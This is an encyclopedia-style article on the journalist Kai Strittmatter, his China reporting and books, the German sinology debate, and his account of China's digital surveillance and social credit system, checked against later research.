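# Kai Strittmatter: sinologist, Süddeutsche Zeitung correspondent and author on China's surveillance state

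## From sinology student to foreign correspondent

Kai Strittmatter, a journalist and author born in 1965 in the Allgäu in southern Germany, became a foreign correspondent for the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a Munich-based national daily, in 1997. He reported from Beijing for about fourteen years, in two postings separated by a long spell in Turkey. People interested in China and artificial intelligence read him mainly for "Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur" (2018), published in English as "We Have Been Harmonised". It describes how the Chinese Communist Party (the Party) uses digital technology and AI to watch and control the population.

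### Munich, Xi'an and Taipei

Strittmatter studied sinology and journalism in Munich, Xi'an and Taipei, according to *Kai Strittmatter*, a 2018 profile by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. He attended Northwest University in Xi'an in 1986–87, according to a fellow student who later reviewed his book for The China Project in *Our future tech dystopia begins in China* (2020).

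In *Chinas neue Macht*, a short book of questions and answers about China, Strittmatter (2020) recalls that when he was a student, everybody, including scholars and Party functionaries, spoke of the country's 3,000 years of history. The Party now insists on 5,000. Archaeologists have dug up a great deal since then, he writes, but nothing that proves the civilisation is older. The earliest Chinese writing, on the oracle bones of the Shang dynasty, is about 3,200 years old, and the beginnings of an organised state under the Shang go back perhaps another 400 years. He attributes the higher figure to the Party's nationalism and its ambition to outdo the rest of the world.

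### Beijing, Istanbul and Beijing again

His first posting in Beijing ran from 1997 to 2005, when the web was new in China and seemed to promise more openness. His former fellow student remembers a journalist at a Chinese state newspaper in the late 1990s recommending the paper's website because it was much more interesting than the print edition. Strittmatter describes the later rise of Sina Weibo, a microblogging service similar to Twitter, in similarly hopeful terms. Citizens pooled what they knew and argued in public, and he thinks they felt for the first time that they were part of a society that deserved the name.

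Strittmatter was living in Turkey when Weibo started in 2009, and he returned to China in 2012, shortly before the Party brought the service under control. For Weibo's best years he had to rely on people who had stayed, such as the writer Murong Xuecun. The China Project quotes Murong's remarks in the book about the "awakening" of that time.

Strittmatter reported from Turkey between 2005 and 2012, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was prime minister. The posting shaped how he reads Xi Jinping, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012. In a December 2018 interview with Anna Zwald for Asia Society Switzerland, *Every Single One of Them Is at the Mercy of the CCP*, he said both leaders had made too many enemies on the way up. He could imagine each fearing that losing office would be the end for himself and his family, and said, "They need to hold on at any cost." He called his thoughts on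 the Party's inner life mostly guesswork, since it is almost a black box to outsiders. He had also left Turkey before some of the events that best fit the comparison, such as the corruption case prosecutors opened against Erdoğan's circle in December 2013 and the failed coup of July 2016.

His return to Beijing coincided with Xi's rise, and he stayed until October 2018. While in China he also wrote for the Tages-Anzeiger, a Zurich daily. In those six years, according to The China Project's summary, he saw the Party bring back ideology, root out foreign ideas and tame the internet, largely through arrests and laws against "rumours". The China scholar Andreas Fulda (2021), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Hybrid Interference and Germany's Increasingly Contentious China Debate*, dates the turn similarly. He describes the decade under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, as semi-liberal. Then, in 2013,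 a Party edict called Document No. 9 banned constitutional democracy and independent journalism from public discussion.

Thorben Pelzer, who reviewed Strittmatter's book for the journal *Comparativ* alongside one by the Cologne historian Felix Wemheuer, points out that Wemheuer assumes the reform period was essentially continuous, while Strittmatter sees a rupture under Xi. The change may have looked a little sharper to Strittmatter because he was away from China for the last seven years before Xi took over. Pelzer nevertheless finds Strittmatter's case for a rupture well documented, above all for changes in language, education and automated government.

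Strittmatter told Zwald that Xi's campaign against corruption was both a weapon against rivals and a sincere effort. Xi had used it to remove powerful opponents, but he also had to clean up because corruption had become one of the biggest threats to Party rule. Strittmatter argued that a campaign works by fear, so officials who are hiding for now will take bribes again once the pressure drops. A lasting solution would need independent courts and media, he said, and Xi had attacked both. He disagreed with the many Chinese intellectuals he had interviewed who did not think Xi intelligent, and considered Xi close to brilliant at power politics.

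Strittmatter also described the Party's control as incomplete. When the United States imposed its first tariffs in 2018, propaganda presented them as proof that the West wanted to stop China's rise. But essays by Chinese academics and economists arguing that Xi had overreached soon circulated online, and the censors failed to catch them all.

### What correspondents and their sources risked

In the same interview, Zwald asked Strittmatter whether he had ever feared for himself, since his book describes how the authorities arrest people, threaten or even torture them, and then have them read out a prepared apology on national television. He replied that foreign reporters in China had traditionally worried about the safety of their Chinese interviewees and friends, and that this was still largely true. The worst a correspondent used to face, he said, was expulsion, which the authorities carried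 out by not extending a visa.

Conditions had become harder, though. Thugs working for state security had physically attacked reporters, especially television crews. The broadcast confessions had shocked everyone and reminded many Chinese of the Cultural Revolution's self-criticism sessions, except that the whole country could now watch. State security had paraded both foreigners and Chinese citizens in this way. Correspondents were among the last groups it had left alone, and Strittmatter would not rule out that it might make an example of one, though he did not call this a daily fear.

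A week later, on 10 December 2018, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor. Fulda writes that the case caused considerable fear among people who study China or work there. He also cites a June 2021 survey by the online magazine ChinaFile, in which only 44 percent of respondents said they would definitely or probably travel to China again.

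### Copenhagen, and how long he was in Beijing

Strittmatter left Beijing in the month that Piper published "Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur", and the SZ made him its Scandinavia correspondent, based in Copenhagen. He moved before most people could have read the book. After reading it, John Naughton assumed in *Networked totalitarianism* that Strittmatter would not be passing through a Chinese airport in the foreseeable future, but that is a reviewer's inference.

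Copenhagen is also his last confirmed post. The 2018 MERICS profile gives his title as Scandinavia correspondent, and a later biography by the conference organiser CYBERSEC Forum still lists him there for the SZ. The biography mentions the American edition of his book, so it probably dates from 2020 or after.

Biographies differ on how long Strittmatter worked in Beijing. CYBERSEC Forum says he was a correspondent there for 16 years and leaves out his time in Turkey. Naughton also leaves out Turkey and has him in Beijing from 1997 "until recently", which would make more than twenty years. His dated postings there, from 1997 to 2005 and from 2012 to October 2018, add up to about 14 years. Counting every calendar year in which he held the post, nine in the first posting and seven in the second, gives 16. Strittmatter himself writes that he lived in China for nearly two decades, which is generous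 even if his time as a student in Xi'an is included.

### MERICS and the sanctions of March 2021

In its biography *Kai Strittmatter*, the Festival of Writing and Ideas lists him as a member of the advisory board of MERICS, an institute the Chinese government later sanctioned. On 22 March 2021, the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada sanctioned four Chinese officials and one Chinese entity over crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where the state has interned Uyghurs. Beijing retaliated the same day. According to Fulda, it sanctioned ten European lawmakers, two academics and four European entities, including MERICS.

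Whether Strittmatter was on the board that day is unconfirmed. MERICS had his profile on its team pages in 2018, and the festival's biography mentions the English edition of his book, so it is plausible that he was a member in early 2021. But the biography is undated, and he could have left the board by then.

### The quarrel with German sinology

Strittmatter has also criticised the discipline that trained him. In an article for the SZ, as Pelzer notes in his review, he objected to the "silence" of Germany's China experts (*Schweigen der China-Kenner*) about the Party's attempts to gain influence abroad. He makes a related complaint throughout *Chinas neue Macht*. The Party, he argues, tells foreigners that China is too exotic for Western logic to grasp, and many cultural relativists believe this and repeat that the country's "national peculiarities" call for just the kind of dictatorship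 it has. He regards this as an orientalism of the Party's own making, and a particularly odd one, since the ideology Xi preaches goes back to Karl Marx, a German.

Other journalists were making the same charge. In *Cultural Relativism and Power Blindness*, published in November 2018, Didi Kirsten Tatlow accused the sinologists who had advised German politics for decades of "Late Orientalism", a romantic view of China that hides the Party's will to power. Her background resembles Strittmatter's. She was studying in Beijing in 1986 and reported from China from 2003 to 2017. She recalls that the West Germans among her fellow students read literature, philosophy or traditional medicine, while students from Eastern Europe and developing countries took up technology and trade. Thorsten Benner, who runs a policy institute in Berlin, then added self-interest as a motive. In a reply that Fulda translates,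 he wrote that a scholar can build "a nice little empire" out of research cooperation with China, provided he stays on good terms with those in power.

Fulda, who sides with the critics, cites some cases that suggest scholars of China censor themselves. A 2018 workshop in Prague invited papers on censorship and self-censorship in Chinese studies and received 56 proposals, none about self-censorship in the West. A doctoral supervisor at the University of St. Gallen reportedly asked a student to delete a tweet critical of the Chinese government because he was worried about his own visa. Fulda concedes that self-censorship is very hard to prove with social science methods, and a handful of cases cannot show how common it is.

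German China scholars responded differently to Beijing's 2021 sanctions. Fulda counts 80 China experts at German universities among the 1,336 scholars who signed a statement of solidarity with those sanctioned. The German Association for Chinese Studies criticised the sanctions without reservation, but the board of the German Association for Asian Studies had still not publicly criticised them when Fulda wrote.

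Sinologists answered the charge of silence, but the replies on record address critics other than Strittmatter. In the first round, in 2019, the sinologist Marina Rudyak wrote that Germany needed more expertise on China and certainly no quarrel among sinologists. Gunter Schubert and Alpermann (2022) gave the fullest defence in *Die jüngste Kontroverse um Zustand und Zukunft der deutschen Chinaforschung*. The two professors had earlier published a newspaper article against what they called "moral crusading". The 2022 paper argues mainly against Fulda and his co-authors and does not list Strittmatter's article among its references.

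They make two arguments that bear on his complaint. One is that anyone who alleges self-censorship has to document it, because without evidence the allegation is mere insinuation. They apply this to the claim that Chinese money has made German universities dependent. David Missal, an activist and China researcher, had asked universities across the country for figures, and by Schubert and Alpermann's count fewer than ten gave concrete numbers. The total he could document was at least 1.96 million euros a year, or 0.006 percent of what German public authorities spent on higher education in 2019. This counts strongly against talk of "massive" funding, but with so few universities giving figures, it does not show that the real sum is small. Schubert and Alpermann themselves want universities to disclose such money.

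Schubert and Alpermann also argue that researchers owe the public knowledge of how people in China think and act, and that trying to understand a regime is not the same as justifying it. Fieldwork in China does require compromises. A team may have to word a project so that Chinese colleagues can take part, or hold back questions that would expose an interviewee to superiors. Critics see this as self-censorship. Schubert and Alpermann reply that researchers disclose their methods when they publish, and that protecting Chinese partners is an obligation. Strittmatter described much the same duty towards his own sources in 2018, so the dispute is over what else scholars leave unsaid to keep access. *Debating Academic Autonomy in the German-Speaking Field of China Studies*, an assessment of the controversy, finds most participants agreed that repression in China and Beijing's readiness to punish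 foreign researchers are major problems.

Schubert and Alpermann also warn scholars against committing in advance to concepts that flatter or condemn the regime. One of their examples of a condemning concept is the "digital surveillance state", a phrase in the German subtitle of Strittmatter's book. Reporters have more freedom here, and Pelzer sees it as an advantage of Strittmatter's profession that he can document his claims thoroughly without having to interpret them in a sober academic tone. He recommends the book to both sinologists and general readers.

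## The books and the prizes

Strittmatter wrote two travel guides before he wrote about dictatorship. The Munich publisher Piper first published everything in the table below, in German. The dates of the guides are less certain than those of the later books, because booksellers mostly list later printings and e-books.

| Book | German edition | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| *Gebrauchsanweisung für China* | No later than 2008; a later edition in 2013 | English: Haus Publishing, around 2008; new edition February 2012 |
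| *Gebrauchsanweisung für Istanbul* | 2010 or earlier | None confirmed |
| "Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur" | October 2018 | English: Old Street (Britain), probably 2019; Custom House (United States), September 2020. Polish: *Chiny 5.0* |
| *Chinas neue Macht* | 2020 | None confirmed |

### The guidebooks

Piper publishes a series of guides called *Gebrauchsanweisung* ("instructions for use"), which deal more with how people in a place behave than with hotels and opening hours. In *Kulturschockfuehrer China*, a student paper from the University of Trier, Hirt classes the 2013 edition of Strittmatter's China guide as a culture-shock guide. Hirt compares it with two competitors, by Anja Obst and Hanne Chen, and asks how far each teaches cultural sensitivity.

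The English version went on sale around the time of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Haus Publishing advertised it with curiosities about the Chinese: they drink their soup rather than eat it, put the surname first, locate good sense in the heart, and treat white as the colour of mourning.

A passage reproduced by the American bookseller Powell's shows Strittmatter's approach more clearly. He starts with a nuisance that many Western travellers will recognise, a night in a hotel on the same floor as a Chinese tour group. He then introduces the Chinese term *re nao*, literally "heat and noise". Most Chinese love it, he writes, and like to go where a crowd has already squeezed together and "all hell has broken loose". He thus recasts what the traveller took for a lack of consideration as a kind of enjoyment with its own name. It is an effective way to teach both a word and some tolerance, though it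 generalises about more than a billion people from one tour group.

The English guide reappeared in February 2012. The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *China* names Stefan Tobler as the translator. The e-book followed in April. Apple Books' description still calls the book amusing and affectionate, but adds that new material "takes a critical look" at the challenges posed by the next global superpower. At least in the publisher's account, the guide was already presenting China as a challenge some months before Xi took over the Party that November, the rupture Strittmatter would later write about. Library Journal's notice of *We Have Been Harmonized* also credits him with *China A-Z*, which is probably the same guide under an earlier English title.

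His posting in Turkey led to the Istanbul guide. Apple Books gives its date as 2010, which may be the year of the e-book rather than the first printing.

### *Chinas neue Macht* in 33 questions

The title of the 2020 book means "China's new power". In the introduction, Strittmatter explains why he thought general readers needed it. He writes that when he began to study Chinese more than three decades earlier, people who talked about China were talking only about China, but now they are always talking about "us" as well, because China has begun to help decide Europe's future.

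He then offers two pictures of the country. In the first, China has found a magic formula that combines autocracy with an economic miracle. People who believe this like to compare Beijing's huge new airport, built in record time, with the long fiasco of Berlin's. The second picture comes from the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan. Strittmatter argues that the Party's reflex in a crisis is to cover up, that this helped the epidemic spread in its critical early phase, and that such a system can become a danger to its own people and to everyone else. He clearly finds the second picture more accurate, since he goes on to describe a country that is turning back into a totalitarian state and building a new kind of digital dictatorship.

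The 33 questions range from "Why do all Chinese people actually look the same?" to whether we must fear China and what we can do about its growing strength. The last three are about the language. Only three questions deal directly with digital control: what the social credit system is, whether the Party will soon be all-seeing and all-knowing, and how citizens feel about high-tech surveillance. Others cover the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and whether Chinese people today know of them, the one-child policy, Falun Gong, Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Taiwan, and why China wants to win the football World Cup.

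Several of the questions are prejudices, which Strittmatter uses to draw readers in. He answers the first by saying that Chinese people do not look the same, even if Western media keep illustrating reports on the actress Zhang Ziyi with photographs of Fan Bingbing. In China, people asked him several times why all Europeans look alike. Psychologists call this the other-race effect, and he describes a 2007 study of how it develops. At three months, babies could tell apart individual white, African and Chinese faces, but at nine months they could do so only with faces from their own group. The effect comes from lack of exposure, so a German who lives in China for a while loses it, as does a Chinese person in Germany. He concludes that a little distrust of one's first perception is healthy.

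The third answer, on the age of China, shows how he argues against the Party. He uses writing to decide between the figure of 3,000 years from his student days and the Party's 5,000. The oldest Chinese characters are on turtle shells and ox shoulder blades, which shamans of the Shang dynasty threw into the fire to read prophecies from the cracks. By that measure, China is about 3,200 years old. He finds no evidence for the Xia, the dynasty that supposedly came before the Shang, and he points out that nobody united China politically until 221 BC.

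A script that has lasted 3,200 years is reason enough for pride, and a person who reads Chinese can still recognise some of the characters on the bones, so it is unclear why the Party would want the extra centuries. He says most observers suspect it envies the greater age of other civilisations, since writing in Mesopotamia and Egypt really is more than 5,000 years old. He does not say who these observers are, and the motive is the most speculative part of the answer.

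The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on what marks the start of civilisation. Counting from the first cities and large waterworks gives a much earlier date. At Liangzhu, near Hangzhou, archaeologists have excavated a walled city with dams that dates from roughly 3300 to 2300 BC, and UNESCO put it on the World Heritage List in 2019. It has no deciphered writing, and whether its builders were "Chinese" depends on the definition. Still, there is more evidence for the Party's 5,000 years than Strittmatter allows in his short answer, and his statement that no find has demonstrably lengthened the history of Chinese civilisation is true only if civilisation begins with writing.

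He also calls the ethnic unity of the Han, who make up just under 92 percent of the population, a fiction. He writes that after two thousand years of wars, colonisation and invasions they have Mongolian, Tibetan, Korean and Turkic ancestry, and that their so-called dialects are separate languages that share a script. Many southerners, he adds, call themselves people of the Tang, after another dynasty, rather than people of the Han, which is why so many Chinatowns have a "street of the Tang people".

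### From difference to similarity

The early guide caters to readers who want to know what is odd about the Chinese, and its publisher promised them soup-drinking and white funerals. In *Chinas neue Macht* Strittmatter argues nearly the opposite, that people in China today have at least as much in common with Westerners as with their own ancestors. They plan their weeks by the Gregorian calendar, trust Western medicine more than Chinese, and now write from left to right instead of top to bottom. His acquaintances in Beijing prefer apartment blocks and villas, and the people keen on the last old courtyard houses are mostly embassy staff and expatriates.

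He attributes the large differences that remain, such as the importance of family and clan, to China having only just stopped being a peasant society. He also uses this explanation to counter the Party's talk of an exotic China, since a book that plays up the exotic helps the Party. Strittmatter adds that the "Chinese wisdom" Xi offers the world is state capitalism combined with the values of a Leninist dictatorship, rather than Confucius or feng shui, and that practically all the ingredients of this mixture came from Europe and the United States.

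He kept his taste for the absurd but put it to a different use. The China guide uses it to invite visitors, telling them to be ready for anything in Beijing, since "it really is unbelievable what can happen here", a line its publishers liked to quote. The fifth answer in the 2020 book starts from much the same observation, with a favourite scene from Jia Zhangke's film *Still Life* (2006), which Jia shot in the ruins of Fengjie shortly before the Three Gorges Dam reservoir flooded the town. In the background, a building fires up rocket engines and takes off into space, and none of the characters looks up.

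Strittmatter then lists some things that are real. In Dalian, a copy of Neuschwanstein castle five times the size of the original went up overnight. In Hebei, a farmer sawed off his own diseased leg because he could not pay a doctor. The Party forbids screenwriters to use time travel, "out of respect for history". It is strictly atheist, yet it orders the Dalai Lama to be reborn, and on Chinese territory. Strittmatter writes that hallucinating in China often means nothing more than looking closely. He had long thought this peculiar to China and other autocracies, but says Donald Trump's election changed his mind.

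The tone is sharper than in the guide, partly because a guidebook, unlike a primer with a title about power, has to make its reader want to travel. The 2012 material also shows that he changed gradually. He dropped the assumption that China mainly concerns the people who go there.

### Editions of "Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur"

*Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur*, the book that made Strittmatter's name abroad, came out between the guides and the primer. Its German subtitle translates as "How China is building the digital surveillance state and thereby challenging us". Most chapter titles name a plain thing, such as the word, the gun, the pen, the net or the sheet of paper. The chapter on artificial intelligence, "The Eye", starts on page 144, after a preface and seven chapters on subjects such as language, terror, propaganda, the internet and enforced forgetting.

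Ruth Martin translated the book into English as *We Have Been Harmonised*. Old Street Publishing, the British publisher according to getAbstract's summary, released it first, and the American edition could quote reviews from The Sunday Times and The Observer when it came out. The title comes from Chinese internet slang. After Hu Jintao made a "harmonious society" the official goal, users began to say that a deleted post had "been harmonised".

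Custom House published the 368-page American hardback, *We Have Been Harmonized* (spelled with a z), on 1 September 2020, according to NetGalley. The Publishers Weekly review credits Martin as the translator of this edition too. Mariner published a paperback on 5 October 2021. The English subtitle, "Life in China's Surveillance State", omits the challenge to "us", and the American blurb reverses the German book's order by opening with facial and voice recognition, GPS tracking and millions of cameras. Readers of the American edition may therefore expect a book about technology, but Strittmatter spends roughly the first half on older instruments of power.

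Apple Books lists the Polish edition as *Chiny 5.0. Jak powstaje cyfrowa dyktatura* ("China 5.0: How a digital dictatorship comes about"), a title that also puts the digital theme first.

### Prizes and selections

Strittmatter's best-documented journalism award is the Theodor Wolff Prize, which he won in 2014 for an article called "Wolfskind" ("Wolf child"). BDZV's *Theodor-Wolff-Preis 2014* (2014), the winners' book of the German newspaper publishers' association, includes it among five winning pieces, which the jury chose from 372 articles by 386 authors. At least two of the other four appeared in autumn 2013, so "Wolfskind" probably dates from that year too, early in his second Beijing posting.

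The prize goes to articles in German newspapers. Its founders modelled it on the Pulitzer and named it after the editor of the *Berliner Tageblatt*, whom the publisher dismissed in 1933 after the Nazis banned the paper for two weeks. BDZV considers it the most prestigious of the roughly 200 journalism prizes in Germany, though as the organiser it may be biased. The prize has existed since the early 1960s, and newspapers take it seriously.

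The 2018 book won the getAbstract International Book Award on 16 October 2019, at the Frankfurt Book Fair. getAbstract (2019), which sells short book summaries, gave two awards for German titles and two for English ones. The other German winner was *Zukunftsblind*, Benedikt Herles's book on technology and politics. Two getAbstract employees and two journalists from the business magazine *Capital* sat on the jury. They praised Strittmatter for explaining to the West how Chinese politics works and how the government makes citizens compliant, and said that China's growing economic power made the subject enormously important. That last point helps explain the choice, which is slightly surprising because getAbstract describes the shortlist as one of business books.

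The other honours for *We Have Been Harmonized* came without a prize. According to the American publisher's blurb, The Washington Post named it a notable work of non-fiction for 2020. Tertulia's listing for the book attributes the newspaper's recommendation to Dina Temple-Raston, who called the China it describes "part George Orwell, part Aldous Huxley". The listing also quotes the American Library Association's list of notable books for 2021.

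In *Buch des Jahres* (2019), a round-up of experts' books of the year in the German foreign-policy magazine Internationale Politik, one contributor chose the German edition. The contributor calls it required reading for anyone who wants to understand the Chinese party-state and, with some irony, "the Great Chairman Xi Jinping".

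## How "Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur" explains digital control

Strittmatter found his reason to write "Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur" on the day Americans elected Donald Trump in 2016. He feared that Trump would damage the West's credibility and its will to resist Beijing, according to The China Project. After his years in Turkey and China, he also recognised "the shameless lie as an instrument of control" in the way Trump and other populists spoke. The chapter on artificial intelligence takes up 36 of the book's roughly 270 pages, and the one on social credit takes up 18.

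"Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur" broadly argues that propaganda and censorship limit what people in China can think about, while cameras, phones and software show the Party what they do. Social credit rewards or penalises them for it. In the book's account, people end up monitoring themselves, so the Party needs less force. The Party then offers its methods and equipment to other governments.

### What people can say and think

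Strittmatter thinks censorship works best on people who no longer notice it. He quotes the sociologist Sun Liping, who says that some questions end up outside a person's "realm of experience and powers of imagination", so nobody asks them. A Beijing high-school teacher told Strittmatter that his pupils are very good with computers and know how to get around the censors, but do it only to follow celebrities. When they come across a foreign version of Chinese history, the teacher said, they look at him helplessly.

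That is one teacher's impression. In his 2019 London Review of Books review, John Lanchester mentions firmer evidence: Chinese internet users have become measurably less likely to use software that gets around the blocks. But the decline could have other causes, since the state has made such software harder to get and most people in China find what they want on Chinese sites.

The Party first had to regain control of the internet. Lanchester describes how it did so after 2012, drawing on Strittmatter and on James Griffiths's *The Great Firewall of China*. The authorities deleted the Weibo accounts of prominent critics overnight, then summoned users with large followings to a conference about their "social responsibility". Two weeks later, on 23 August 2013, police arrested the investor Charles Xue, one of Weibo's best-known users. He soon appeared on state television from his cell, weeping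 and apologising. From September, anyone who posted a "rumour" risked three years in prison if 500 people shared it or 5,000 clicked on it, thresholds that practically every post by a user with a million followers would reach.

Much of daily life moved to WeChat, an app for chatting, paying, ordering taxis and filing for divorce. Its group chats hold at most 500 people, so users can talk to friends but cannot easily reach strangers. Lanchester concludes that the Party is more interested in isolating people from one another than in silencing them.

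This part of the account still holds. Baidu's online encyclopaedia had entries for 1988 and 1990 but none for 1989, the year of the Tiananmen killings. AI systems now have the same gap. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and in January 2025 users abroad found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss Tiananmen.

### Cameras, phones and the companies behind them

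For the chapter on AI, Strittmatter visited companies that sell surveillance software. The marketing director of the facial recognition company Megvii told him "We want to give the city eyes", and added that the data was quite safe because the police stored it. At its competitor SenseTime, he heard that cameras could predict when a crowd was about to form and would flag anyone walking against the flow as "abnormal". At iFlytek, China's biggest voice recognition company, someone called the country a "test laboratory".

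These sales pitches show what the companies wanted to sell and how freely they talked about it, but they are weak evidence that the products worked. *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018), a Fortune article from the same period, reports SenseTime's claim that its system had helped police in Guangzhou identify more than 2,000 suspects and arrest more than 800 since the previous year. Skynet, the national camera network the state launched in 2005, uses Megvii's software. A Chinese newspaper credited the network's AI-equipped cameras with catching some 2,000 suspects since 2016. If that is right, millions of cameras led to two or three arrests a day in a country of 1.4 billion people.

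Strittmatter's claims are better supported where he checked something himself. He told Zwald that iFlytek's Chinese website advertised a laboratory the company ran with the Ministry of Public Security. The English website did not mention the laboratory, while the company sold its voice recognition to BMW, Volkswagen and Toyota.

In a January 2021 NPR interview, *Facial Recognition And Beyond*, Strittmatter also describes how police arrested two friends of his who were interested in politics. They were on their way to a poetry reading in support of the students in Hong Kong, which they had agreed on WeChat to attend. He says they were clearly arrested because of their messages. That is plausible, but an informer or police surveillance of the event could also explain the arrests, and reading someone's messages does not require AI.

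The technology has done its most obvious harm in Xinjiang. Strittmatter describes police posts every hundred metres, compulsory satellite trackers in cars, face scans at petrol stations and an app that opens every resident's phone to the authorities. The state also uses free health clinics to collect fingerprints and DNA. Here he relies partly on researchers, among them Adrian Zenz, who calls it a "high-tech version of the Cultural Revolution". The repression itself is well established. *Turning ghosts into humans* (Clarke, 2021) cites an estimate that the state detained up to one million people there without trial between 2016 and 2019, while Lanchester gives 1.5 million.

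Strittmatter claims that software alone decided to intern some people in Xinjiang, because "police officers don't check each individual case". It is unclear how often this happened. Clarke describes another system there that looks for a "negative mindset" in tiny changes of facial expression. Facial movements are a poor guide to what a person feels, let alone plans, but such a system can ruin lives whether or not it is accurate.

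In 2018 Strittmatter wrote that Chinese start-ups faced barely any legal limits on their use of personal data. This is no longer true, because China passed a data protection law in 2021, and since June 2025 companies may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. Both sets of rules leave room for police cameras, so they restrict the companies he visited much more than the state. On policing, Liyanage (2024) similarly concludes in *Tyranny of City Brain* that China is developing AI for a "precision authoritarianism" that it can also export.

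### Social credit

Strittmatter's main example of social credit is Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province. Every resident started with 1,000 points. Those with more than 1,050 could become AAA citizens, and those with fewer than 600 were D citizens, who were officially classed as dishonest. In one neighbourhood he visited, a woman had earned five points by lending her basement to a choir that sang revolutionary songs. Residents lost points for jaywalking, downloading pirated material or letting a dog foul the lawn. Supporters of the scheme told him that people had begun to film each other's misdemeanours, and that anyone who petitioned a government department would fall into the lowest category.

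Later fieldwork supports much of this. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of a city they call "Meritown". Because they withhold the city's real name, the study cannot be used to check claims about Rongcheng itself, but the system is nearly the same. People start with 1,000 points and receive grades from AAA to D. Of the 389 rules, 265 carry penalties. Two thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. The police monitor people with a D grade.

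The study also shows how little of this depends on advanced technology. Staff of village and neighbourhood committees report things like who puts out rubbish incorrectly. Existing law covered 66 percent of the offences. The city also uses the scheme to discipline government employees, who face closer scrutiny than other residents and can lose points for playing cards at work. The scheme Strittmatter described was real but unusually ambitious, and only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had such a system.

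Strittmatter is less reliable on the national blacklists. He told NPR that people land on them when their social credit is "down", and that the system had banned more than 17 million people from flying in 2018. Stanford SCCEI treats the blacklists, which are for serious legal violations, as separate from the city scores. Most people on the best-known list have defied a court order, usually to pay a debt. The official figure for 2018, about 17.5 million, counts blocked attempts to buy a plane ticket, so it can include the same person many times.

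Strittmatter was more careful about the social credit system as a whole, telling Zwald in December 2018 that it was "only one piece in the puzzle" and probably not a decisive one. He said that Western media found it "very sexy" and that he had written a lot about it himself because it illustrated the Party's intentions so well. It also had an economic purpose, and nobody knew whether there would be one system or several in 2020.

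Some reviewers left out these reservations. *Weltmacht und Menetekel* (Martin, 2019) describes a system in which a person who misses a visit to relatives can lose points and put friends at risk too. Lanchester expected a nationwide version in 2020. That was the target in the government's 2014 plan, and Lin Junyue, one of the system's planners, repeated it in the American magazine *The Nation*.

It did not happen. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* explains that the focus on 2020 had misled people, and that "digitalisation" in the system could mean little more than uploading spreadsheets. The Party still clearly wanted to connect the data and use it to strengthen its rule. Noesselt's *Chinas Sozialkreditsysteme* (2022) found many separate schemes under one name. A Leiden doctoral thesis, *Trust is good, control is better*, likewise finds that the Party's technological vision often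 clashed with what officials achieved in practice.

As of January 2026, China had not enacted a national law on social credit, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The recent activity concerns companies. *Corporate Reputation in China*, by the law firm CMS, explains that new national rules on how companies can have negative records removed took effect on 1 April 2026. CMS also reports that the government published a plan the next day to work towards a unified evaluation, but that not even companies have a single overall score yet.

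Critics of the Western picture of social credit object more to newspapers and the general debate than to Strittmatter's book. In *China's Social Credit System*, an essay from late 2022, Timo Daum disputes an SZ article's claim about China that "Surveillance is total", without naming the article's author. He thinks the system is mainly meant to create trust in business, since lenders and customers in China had few ways to check whom they were dealing with. Strittmatter had already conceded an economic motive, so on this point they differ mostly in emphasis.

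In *Untrustworthy*, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum raises an objection that is harder to answer: people who treat China as a "blank slate" for hypothetical fears cause more confusion than clarity. This could apply to Strittmatter's most frightening piece of evidence. The woman in charge of the social credit system in Shanghai asked him to imagine a time when nobody would mention it any more, because "nobody will even have harmful thoughts anymore". The quotation is valuable evidence of what a senior official hoped for, but it does not show that the system could achieve it. Another insider, a Peking University professor who advised on social credit, told Strittmatter that a central national database could be "dangerous" for privacy, though he was also excited to be part of the project.

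### Skynet and Bentham's panopticon

Strittmatter uses the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late 18th century, to explain how people internalize surveillance. A guard in a central tower can see into every cell in the ring around him, but the prisoners cannot see him. Since they never know whether he is looking, they have to behave as if he always is, so a single guard can control the whole prison. The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the design a model of modern power. Strittmatter quotes him on the person who knows he is visible and so "becomes the principle of his own subjection".

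In 2018 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, tweeted that Skynet could scan the faces of all 1.4 billion Chinese in one second. Strittmatter told Zwald he did not believe it, but that it was enough if people thought it was true. He also told NPR that a person who believes it no longer needs a policeman on the corner, "because you're becoming your own policeman".

He was right to doubt the claim. Lanchester states as fact a version of it in which Skynet can identify any one citizen within a second. That would be much easier than scanning everyone, since the computer only has to compare one face with 1.4 billion stored portraits. But even if the software confused two strangers once in a million comparisons, each search would return about 1,400 wrong people.

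The idea that belief in surveillance is enough to control people is difficult to disprove, because it holds whether or not the cameras work. Lanchester accepts this and writes that the technology "doesn't need to work in order to work". A fair test would be whether people know about the surveillance and behave differently because of it.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. The newspaper made its boast in English on Twitter, which China blocks, so that message was for foreigners. But official media boasted at home too. Liyanage quotes a 2017 article in *People's Weekly* that compared 50,000 cameras to 50,000 "sleepless police officers". Sometimes people knew too little about social credit to internalise it. Reporters whose article appeared in The Nation met nobody in Hangzhou who had heard of the city's scheme.

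Some people clearly do not police their own behaviour. Strittmatter's two friends arranged to attend a political poetry reading on an app that they had every reason to think the state was reading. When Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning colleagues about the coronavirus, died of it in February 2020, Chinese social media filled with anger and calls for free speech. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested against the lockdowns, and some demanded that Xi resign. These cases show that the self-control Strittmatter describes is far from complete, though they do not refute him, since people who keep quiet leave no trace.

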